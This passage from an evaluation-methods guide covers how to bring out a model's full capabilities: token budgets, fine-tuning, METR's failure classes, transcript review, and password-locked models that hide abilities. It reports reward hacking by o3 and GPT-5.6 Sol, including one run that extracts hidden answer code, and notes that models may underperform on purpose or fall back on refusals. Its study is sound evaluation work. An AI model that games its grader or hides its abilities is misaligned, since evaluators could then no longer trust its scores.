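The HealthBench gain is probably overstated. A small language model graded the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger graders with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but pass@10 counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts scores at least 0.38, so a single upward error can turn a failure into a pass. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a task whose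 answers all deserved 0.30 would pass 37% of the time with one attempt and 99% with ten. The grader was much more reliable on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

### Longer tasks and newer models

In its July summary, AISI compared the number of tokens agents need for a task with the time skilled people need. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks, it used the successful run by any agent that took the fewest tokens. Token use was roughly proportional to human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person an hour would then need roughly 18 to 60 times as many tokens as one that takes a minute. Tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has checked it only in software and security.

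A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that the task The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also affects estimates of time horizons. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of solving AISI's capture-the-flag challenges that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on challenges that take a person about 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

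Low limits can hide more of what newer models can do. In the June study, newer models clearly gained more from each tenfold increase in the limit on the capture-the-flag challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. The other three benchmarks with enough tasks to compare showed little or no such trend. Newer models improved on older ones mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, while their savings in tokens were less consistent.

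*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, reports no consistent trend in the gain per token, but agrees that the largest useful budget has grown. That growth alone could explain why low limits understate newer models more. If two models improve equally fast with added tokens but one keeps improving for longer, stopping early understates that model more.

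### Paying for enough runs

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that about 8% of its security tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, five attempts at all 240 buffer programs would cost $12,000.

Much of that money is spent on failed runs. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared 27 models on 191 tool-use tasks and found that failed runs typically took about twice as many rounds as successful ones. AISI suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, at several token limits. This cost should fall at first as the limit rises, then climb once most of the extra tokens go to runs that would fail anyway.

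The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating what an attack costs, but it can be too low for measuring the most a model can do. Suppose 100 runs cost $300 and produce 20 successes at a low limit, but cost $1,000 and produce 28 at a high one. The cost per success rises from $15 to about $36, but an evaluator who chose the low limit would miss 8 successes that a wealthy attacker might pay for.

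Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, whereas the full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so short runs are better for ranking models than for estimating the most they can do.

Evaluators can also run fewer repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops running a task once the estimate is precise or stable enough. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut 57% to 97% of planned runs without materially changing the scores. The main danger is missing rare successes, and the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will fail 50 times in a row about 36% of the time, so an evaluator who stopped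 after those 50 failures could record a zero for a task that the model would probably solve within 100 attempts.

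## Fine-tuning on a small number of examples

M-Large failed all five attempts on 82 of the 240 programs. It might solve some of these with better prompts, tools and budgets, and others with fine-tuning.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a study of models trained to hide abilities, notes that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do. This is one reason to fine-tune a model when evaluating it. The other is that an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune it too.

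### The procedure

The training examples should resemble the test tasks without duplicating them. For the buffer tasks, an evaluator might collect 200 other vulnerable programs with working exploits and discard any that are versions of a test program. The evaluator has to judge how similar the two sets should be. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that training directly on the tested task can teach a skill the model lacked. But if the training tasks are too different, the training may not fix whatever holds the model back on the test.

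The evaluator sets aside 40 of the 200 programs as a development set, trains on up to 160, and keeps the original 240 for the final score.

Training can adjust every weight or only a small added set. The most common way to add a small set is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + AB$$

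Here $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, so LoRA trains $r(d+k)$ parameters instead of $dk$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 8$, that is 65,536 instead of 16.8 million. LoRA saves memory, but *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper on how much information models absorb in training, finds that small adapters fall short of full fine-tuning when training provides more information than they can store. If LoRA produces no gain, it is worth training all the weights before giving up.

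A model that sees the same 160 programs many times starts to memorise them, and its score on other programs can fall. The evaluator therefore saves a copy of the weights at intervals and keeps the one with the best development score. With 40 development programs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the choice between two copies with similar scores is close to arbitrary.

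The evaluator then repeats the training with different numbers of examples and plots the test scores. For M-Large, using the same scaffold and one attempt per program, the learning curve might look like this:

| Training examples | 0 | 10 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs exploited | 42% | 53% | 57% | 58% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, and with only ten examples, the score also depends heavily on which ten are used. Several random draws at each size give a steadier curve. If the curve flattens, more examples of the same kind probably won't help much, though examples of another kind might.

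Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on unrelated question sets after training on new facts. A fine-tuned agent that fails a task may have become worse at using its tools, so the evaluator should compare its score with the original model's and use the higher one.

### Cheap labels and good ones

An evaluator with a limited budget for solved examples may have to choose between a few that an expert has checked and many from a cheaper, less reliable source. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice on yes/no questions about short texts. They priced a correct label at one notional dollar and a label from a small, error-prone model at ten cents, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of the two.

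With a budget of up to $64, buying only cheap labels worked best. Between $256 and $512, a mixture of cheap and correct labels worked better, and from $1,024, buying only correct labels worked best. Cheap labels are accurate enough to improve the model at first, but after enough of them, their errors limit further progress.

With the best mixture at each budget, average accuracy rose from 70% at $65 to 87% at $4,097. Guessing would score 50%, and few-shot prompting without training reached only 58%. Putting two solved examples into every prompt, during both training and testing, raised accuracy at $65 to 75% but added at most 2 points at larger budgets.

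Larger models seemed to need fewer examples. On a yes/no version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 correct labels brought out most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini scored 92% after ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call the GPT-4o-mini result weak evidence because OpenAI's training differed in several ways from their own.

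The dollar thresholds should not be applied to the buffer tasks, because a solution there is a long series of commands and one wrong step can make the whole example useless. The problem is worse for tasks that nobody can check well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no human labels or train only on easier tasks, and found that none performed reliably on the three realistic difficulties they set.

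### Demonstrations or rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example solutions, making each of their tokens more probable. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a grader but no example solutions. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For the buffer tasks, a grader only has to run the program and check whether the exploit worked. The model can also find methods that no human would have demonstrated.

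Reinforcement learning, however, needs some successes to reward. If M-Large succeeded in 0.1% of attempts, eight attempts at each of 160 programs would produce about one success. In that case, an evaluator could award partial credit, start with easier programs, or use supervised training first.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, analyse how the starting success rate limits the result. Many forms of reinforcement learning penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty and $p$ the original chance of success on a task. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, their formula implies that the ideal result of training is a success rate of

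$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

Training multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, whatever the starting odds. With $\beta = 0.2$, this factor is about 148. A success rate of 1% rises to 60%, but a rate of one in a million rises only to about 0.015%. Real training can do better on a particular task, because practice on other tasks may carry over. A weaker penalty (a smaller $\beta$) also allows larger changes.

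Supervised training has the opposite strength. It can make a model produce solutions it would never have found, if someone else can supply them.

### Training only a few parameters

Some researchers restrict the training instead of the examples, to see how small a change to the model is enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, trained small sets of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning they recovered. If $S_0$ is the score of the pretrained model, $S_k$ its score after training $k$ parameters, and $S_{\text{full}}$ its score after full fine-tuning, the share recovered is

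$$\frac{S_k - S_0}{S_{\text{full}} - S_0}$$

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models' scores, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For example, if the pretrained model scored 40% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 60%. The relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered fit a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The pattern held across different kinds of task, several model families and reasoning models.

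"Up to half" describes the best cases. This gap also differs from the elicitation gap defined earlier, because its upper end is the performance of full fine-tuning, which a better scaffold or prompt might beat. At the lower end, a model with only pretraining may fail partly because it doesn't give answers in the expected form. Training a few parameters could be enough to fix that.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with reinforcement learning. They multiplied a handful of trained numbers by fixed random matrices, so that each number adjusted weights throughout the model. Training 13 numbers this way raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, from 76% to 91% on the school-level word problems in GSM8K. Supervised training of 13 numbers reached only 83%.

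They suggest that the difference comes from what the model has to learn. Supervised training pushes the model to reproduce everything in a written solution, including much that is irrelevant to getting the answer right, such as its choice of words. A reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, but all of it is about whether the attempt succeeded.

The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, less than a third of the 704 bits in each random 64-token sequence that *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained models to memorise. An update of 208 bits is too small to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues think the training may mainly have changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

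A better prompt might have produced much of the same gain. In a second comparison, Morris and colleagues took the original model's GSM8K score from another study, where it was 88.2% instead of 76%. After they trained 13 parameters in that setup, the model scored 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. An evaluator should therefore measure the gain from fine-tuning against the original model's best score with any prompt.

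The result on harder problems is more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. But the tasks were all mathematical, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to perform as well.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

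Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues simulated an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

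They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. For biology, they then trained the model to answer specialist questions and find errors in laboratory procedures, with access to a web browser. For security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, most of them at high-school or college level. They used its score on Cybench, a separate set of challenges, to decide when to stop training, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

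Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of 20%. The trained version still scored below experts at correcting laboratory procedures. In security, the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. Supervised training on a stronger model's successful runs did not help either, and none of the additional methods raised scores by more than 4 points.

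Wallace and colleagues compared the trained versions of gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3 and, in biology, also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests and about level with it on four biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that threshold in either field, even with this training.

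Wallace and colleagues also concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look stronger by comparison. Their comparison therefore probably overstates how much the release added, so the missing fine-tuning does not undermine their conclusion.

The finding that gpt-oss stayed below the threshold is less certain, because the study may have missed some of what the model could do. The study used small training sets and simple scaffolds, and it did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Many of the failures on security tasks also came from poor time management and clumsy tool use, so a better scaffold might have helped. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They add that if each release is compared only with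 existing models, a series of small increases in capability could reach a dangerous level.

METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its safety group. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR was therefore checking a nearly finished study and had little room to propose a different one.

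### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

M-Large rose from 42% to 58%. The examples may have brought out a skill it already had, or they may have taught it to exploit buffers.

Whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or taught a new one makes little difference for an attacker who has the resources to do the same training. It matters more when the evaluator wants to know what people without access to the weights might get from the model, or how few resources someone else would need to reproduce the result. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out an existing ability, while teaching a new one takes more information, which is a higher barrier.

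To judge whether training taught a model a new capability or elicited an existing one, Li and Liu propose looking at what the original model can produce within a realistic number of attempts. They argue that the type of training is not enough to tell. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions can pass on methods that the original model would almost never produce, while reinforcement learning may only make existing methods more reliable.

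**Repeated attempts by the original model.** Before training, M-Large exploited 66% of the programs within five attempts, so a score of 58% on the first attempt after training may only mean that it succeeds more consistently. To test this, the evaluator can give the original model a hundred attempts at each program that M-Large first exploited after training. If it exploits most of them at least once, that is strong evidence that it already had the skill, because a guess almost never works on tasks like these. If it never succeeds, the result is ambiguous, because it might still have an ability that ordinary sampling does not reveal.

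**Learning curves.** A model that needs only ten examples has probably learned less from them than one that needs ten thousand. Donoway and colleagues make this precise by counting bits. Before training on each example, they record how surprised the model is by the right answer, measured as $\ell_i = -\log_2(\text{probability of the answer})$. After training on $n$ examples, they calculate

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

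where EDL stands for excess description length and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average surprise on new examples. The result estimates how much the model learned that also applies beyond the training set.

For instance, suppose two models each train on 100 yes/no questions. Both guess at first, with a loss of 1 bit per question, until they suddenly become good at the task and the loss falls to 0.1 bits. If the first model improves after 5 questions and the second after 80, their totals are $5 + 9.5 - 10 = 4.5$ bits and $80 + 2 - 10 = 72$ bits. They end with the same accuracy, but the second needed 16 times as much information.

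Donoway and colleagues report that the number of bits per example falls steadily with the size of the training set when a model already has the skill, but rises at first when the model has to learn the skill. An evaluator has to include small training sets to see this difference. In the example above, someone who started with 100 questions would see a decline for both models. Learning the answer format can also distort the start of the curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

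The researchers tested the idea by first teaching models a related skill, such as multiplication written in a different way. The models then needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, leaving nothing to learn, the measure fell almost to zero, as it should. These experiments show that the measure responds to what a model already knows. The measure has not been extended to reinforcement learning, and it depends on the training method, so evaluators have to use the same method for every model they compare.

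**Transfer to different tasks.** If M-Large trains only on buffer overflows and also gets better at attacking websites, the examples cannot have taught it the specific methods for websites. They might still have taught it a general habit, such as testing an exploit before submitting it. If it doesn't improve at attacking websites, that shows little, because the training may have brought out an existing skill that only helps with buffer overflows.

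One check is to train a weaker model on the same examples. Suppose M-Small scores 5% before training. If the same 160 examples raise its score to 50%, either they supply most of what the task requires or the test questions are too similar to them. If M-Small reaches only 8%, M-Large contributed something that the examples did not, which could be either the skill itself or a greater ability to learn. The comparison is therefore better at detecting examples that reveal too much than at proving that M-Large already had the skill.

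Training only 13 parameters limits what a model can learn, but their 208 bits can still specify a simple new rule, such as the order in which to try a few known methods. Failure after training so few parameters is weaker evidence that a skill is missing than failure after training many. With the same 13 parameters, Qwen gained 15 points from reinforcement learning but only 7 from supervised training, so an evaluator who tried only supervised training would have underestimated how much the model could already do.

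### When the developer gives no fine-tuning access

Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service without releasing the weights. This is useful, but it limits how users can train the model. For example, Mallen and Belrose could not stop training early or start with fewer than ten examples on the service they used.

Without any such service, evaluators usually prompt a helpful-only version of the model instead, which the developer has trained not to refuse. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* explains how to justify this. The developer lists the reasons the model might underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, and argues that the helpful-only training removes most of them. It then has to argue separately that the model is not deliberately underperforming on the few tasks that matter most. Evaluators can strengthen the test by including solved examples in the prompt and allowing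 many attempts, but they could still miss a skill that only training would bring out.

The developer can also do the fine-tuning and let outsiders examine it, as OpenAI did with METR. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it worked from unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. Reviewers with this kind of access can find a missing experiment or a weak baseline, but they depend on the developer to run the tests.

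An evaluator could instead fine-tune an open-weight model of similar strength and assume that the closed model would gain about as much. This gives a rough margin at best, because gains can vary widely between domains even when the same company trains the same model. Fine-tuning gpt-oss produced large gains on some biology tests and almost none in security.

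## Sorting failures into fixable and real

Even with good prompts, tools and training, an agent will fail many test runs. Some failures come from a weakness in the model. Others come from a crash, a refusal or a misunderstanding that an evaluator could quickly fix, and counting those against the model understates what it can do. To tell the difference, evaluators read transcripts, which are the full records of what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned.

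METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines are still the most detailed public procedure for separating fixable failures from real ones. They are part of its *Autonomy evals guide*, which is still at version 0.1.

### Three classes of failure

METR classifies a failure by how easy it would be to fix, and whether the fix would also work on other tasks.

A spurious failure has an easy fix that works almost everywhere. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions, or a model may submit an answer without checking it, even though it has most of its token budget left. METR also counts refusals as spurious, because a little fine-tuning will probably remove them.

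A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept or fail to use information from earlier in a long run. The name is slightly misleading, because METR includes failures that a much more sophisticated scaffold might prevent. The class could also include technical mistakes that a model made on purpose.

A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to fix on the task at hand, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere. METR also treats a browsing tool's misreading of one particular website as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because writing special code for each such website would tailor the tool to the test.

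Similar mistakes can be either spurious or real failures. A failure caused by not having today's date is spurious, because one sentence in every prompt would fix it, while a failure caused by lacking an obscure fact that only one task requires is real. Always underestimating how many tokens an approach will take is a bad habit that training could correct, but erring in both directions probably reflects poor judgement. For failures caused by habits, METR's test is whether an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct the mistake.

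### From the development set to the final score

The guidelines set out the work in this order:

1. Give the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best available scaffold.
2. Run it on the development set and find the main causes of failure. Fix the spurious ones, and try to reduce the others through training or a better scaffold.
3. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and every major type of failure has had attention. The evaluator may stop earlier after dealing with the five biggest causes, if new types keep appearing.
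4. Run the test set and find the cause of every failure.
5. For each spurious failure, fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the faulty step and continue from there, or count the run as a success.
6. Leave the real failures as they are.
7. Have a third party read the transcripts. Every failed run needs an explanation, and the reviewer checks that it was not spurious and that the evaluator made the required effort to fix that type of failure on the development set.

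Before the test, the evaluator must decide whether to repair failures classed as tradeoffs during the test, like spurious failures, or to work on them beforehand and accept any that remain.

Fixing only spurious failures prevents tuning on the test set. Restoring instructions that a bug cut off gives the model no information about the answer. But if the evaluator reads a failed buffer exploit, sees that the model misunderstood the program's memory layout, and adds an explanation to the prompt, the final score will partly reflect the evaluator's insight.

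At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR suggests testing this claim later by asking another team to find one.

### Sixty runs and nine spurious failures

Suppose M-Large attempts 60 new buffer programs once each, succeeding on 18 and failing on 42. The evaluator reads the transcripts and finds that 9 of the failures were spurious. In 5 of them the debugger crashed on startup, and in the other 4 the model stopped to ask a nonexistent user for permission. The score depends on what the evaluator does with those 9 runs.

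| Treatment of the 9 runs | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 18 of 60 | 30% |
| Drop them | 18 of 51 | 35% |
| Fix the faults and rerun; 4 succeed | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Credit all 9 as successes | 27 of 60 | 45% |

Counting the 9 programs as successes assumes that M-Large would have exploited all of them, although it exploited only 18 of the 51 it attempted without a spurious fault. The assumption is especially doubtful for the 4 runs where it asked for permission, because a model may be more likely to stop and ask when it is stuck. Rerunning the 9 programs would test the assumption. The 45% is still useful as an upper bound on the score without these faults. OpenAI set a similar bound by counting Astra's refusals as correct answers.

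Reruns can also inflate a score if the evaluator counts too many failures as spurious, because each rerun gives the model another attempt. If M-Large had a 30% chance of succeeding on each program and the evaluator reran every failure once, the model's expected score would rise to 51% even though the agent hadn't improved. A repair that changes the scaffold or the prompt might also break runs that had succeeded, so it is best to rerun all 60 programs after one.

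Correcting the faulty step and continuing saves tokens on a long run, but a person who edits the agent's work can easily steer it towards the answer.

### How far METR has tested its method

In 2024, METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three classes behave as it expected.

METR then tried the classification on GPT-4o, using a simple scaffold and 77 tasks. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. It also sorted the mistakes into 17 more specific types, and the five most common accounted for about 74% of them. The rule that lets evaluators stop after the five biggest causes could therefore leave about a quarter of such mistakes unaddressed.

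METR also repaired one type of mistake, in which the agent jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. It took 10 failed runs, rewound each to the mistake, sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the 10 runs then succeeded. In three of the other six, the agent got stuck repeating itself until it ran out of tokens.

The result is evidence that some failures of this type are fixable, and a good reason not to give the model credit for all of them. But with only 10 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate extends from about 12% to 74%, and METR had picked the runs from tasks where it expected many spurious failures. METR also did not compare them with runs that it rewound and continued without filtering the actions, so the model might have succeeded in some of them just because it got a second attempt.

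METR argued that a scaffold could catch this mistake automatically, because GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised the mistake in all 20 cases METR showed it. But a model that answered "unsupported" every time would have done equally well on those cases, and a scaffold's check would also need to accept sound steps.

### Finding failures in thousands of transcripts

Under METR's guidelines, someone should read every test run that scores below full marks. That is reasonable for 42 failed runs, but not for the 6,390 transcripts in AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, many of which are more than 10,000 words long. The transcripts came from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag challenges ten times. AISI gave each model a code name made up of a letter for the developer (A or B) and a number for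 the order of release.

The AISI researchers first read a small sample of transcripts, then searched for the problems they had noticed. About 30% of model B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts, about 85 per attempt. An evaluator who hadn't read the transcripts would have recorded these refusals as wrong answers. Another model, B5, triggered a warning about its developer's usage policy in 31% of its transcripts.

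Other models began a task and later gave up. On ten challenges that no model solved, 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 claimed the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave instructions to a user. All three called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold's instructions required a tool call in every message. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, reports a rate below 50% for two of the agents.

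Giving up is harder to classify as a spurious or real failure, because a model may stop out of bad habit, which a firmer prompt would help correct, or because it has run out of ideas. AISI counted how often these behaviours occurred but did not rerun the tasks with the problems fixed, so its counts do not measure how many more tasks the models could have solved. It says B4 in particular might have scored much higher.

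The transcripts also showed that A3 and A4 used hardly any reasoning tokens, even though AISI had set the reasoning models to "high". Reporting only the setting would have misrepresented the actual test conditions.

Language models can do much of the searching. AISI had GPT-4.1 check one message at a time for a given statement, which was more reliable than giving it a whole transcript. Checking 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost roughly £2,100 per statement, and probably less because successful transcripts tend to be shorter.

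Simple word searches are easy to run but miss a lot. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, searched security transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found some refusals, but models also refused in many other ways. They recommend reading a deliberately varied sample of runs, including runs that ended close to a token limit, runs from tasks with mixed results, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Evaluators need to read successes as well as failures to find any that the model did not earn.

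### Signs that something is wrong

Some faults are easier to see in the pattern of scores than in any one transcript. METR's guidelines list several warning signs:

| Sign | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Low scores on easy tasks | Poor elicitation, such as a tool the model does not know how to use |
| Some successes on very hard tasks | Tasks where a lucky guess can score well |
| Very different scores when the same task is repeated | Ambiguous instructions, crashes, poor elicitation or lucky guesses |
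| A much higher score on one task than on others of similar difficulty | A wrong estimate of the task's difficulty, or a fault in the task |
| A development score far above the test score | Elicitation that fits the development tasks too closely |
| A total that falls after the evaluator excludes or reruns runs | An evaluator who is adjusting the result |

None of these signs is proof. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task, and variation that wide is surprising. But on a pass/fail task, a model with a 50% chance of success will get both passes and failures in 15 out of 16 sets of five attempts. METR also notes in its companion protocol that results can vary a lot between runs, even with the same agent and prompt and the randomness setting at zero.

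Differences between the development and test scores are also noisy. If M-Large's true success rate were the same on both sets, a gap at least as large as the one between 60% on 40 development programs and 45% on 60 test programs would occur by chance about one time in seven. METR suggests checking whether an agent with less tuning does better on the test set. If it does, the tuning has probably gone too far.

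The last sign is in the table because a developer that wants its model to look safe has a reason to find excuses for discarding successes. METR therefore says that evaluators should not use their discretion over spurious failures to lower the total. This protects against understating a dangerous ability, but it also biases scores upward.

For its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read failed runs and identified 7 tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent lacked. Removing them raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called the procedure "highly biased" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. Removing the same tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by about the same proportion, 28%, so the faults barely affected the comparison between the two models.

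### Successes that the model did not earn

METR asks for specific evidence that a model has memorised a task's solution before the evaluator excludes the task, because a high score alone could mean that the model is good at it. This evidence can be long passages copied from a published solution, a high score despite confused reasoning, or a complete program written in one attempt when the task normally takes many rounds of debugging.

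For the buffer tasks, the evaluator could also change the buffer size and program layout so that a memorised exploit no longer works. If M-Large still succeeds, it can at least adapt what it remembers.

Faulty graders are another source of unearned successes. METR allows evaluators to change and rerun a task after a success only if the task has a clear bug, or if new human attempts show that it is much easier than the original attempts suggested. These conditions are stricter than those for failures, to stop evaluators from explaining successes away.

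A grader can also work as intended but check too little. METR evaluated early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it was, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was low quality. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model's score on automatic tests may overstate how much of a programmer's job the model can do.

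Some models exploit the scoring itself, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Reward hacking was over 43 times more common on RE-Bench than on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. This may be because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. However, the RE-Bench tasks are also harder and were run with different scaffolds, so the cause can't be isolated from this comparison.

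Reading transcripts seems to catch reward hacking better than adding tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting it in unambiguous cases, while hidden tests added very little.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed that 14 of these were reward hacks. Counting those 14 runs (under 4% of the total) as failures cut the estimated time horizon by over a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The monitor had caught 95% of known reward hacks by other models, but it may be worse at spotting new kinds.

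These corrections lowered the total, a warning sign under METR's own guidelines when evaluators rescore failures. As a safeguard, METR counted only unambiguous cases, described how it found them and published the estimate with and without the corrections.

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to make some results almost unusable. The newsletter Secure AI Now, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, reports METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

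| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each way of scoring a cheating run has a different weakness. Counting it as a failure is fair if the question is whether the model solved the task as intended. But the model might have solved the task without cheating if it had found no shortcut, so the resulting 11.3 hours is not an upper limit on its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

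METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models.

The better remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task, as with a spurious failure. Asking the model not to exploit the loophole may not be enough. In one comparison in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a model exploited the scoring in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

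## Testing elicitation on models that hide abilities

Fine-tuning raised M-Large's score from 42% to 58%. Nobody knows the highest score M-Large could reach, so 58% may reflect nearly all of its ability or only part of it. To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose highest score they already know. They make one by training a model to do a task well only when a password appears in the prompt, then try to recover the ability without the password.

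Researchers can then report a method's recovery rate, which is the share of the password's gain in score that the method achieves without the password. If a locked copy of M-Large exploited 10% of the programs without the password and 42% with it, a prompt that raised the score from 10% to 34% would have a recovery rate of 75%.

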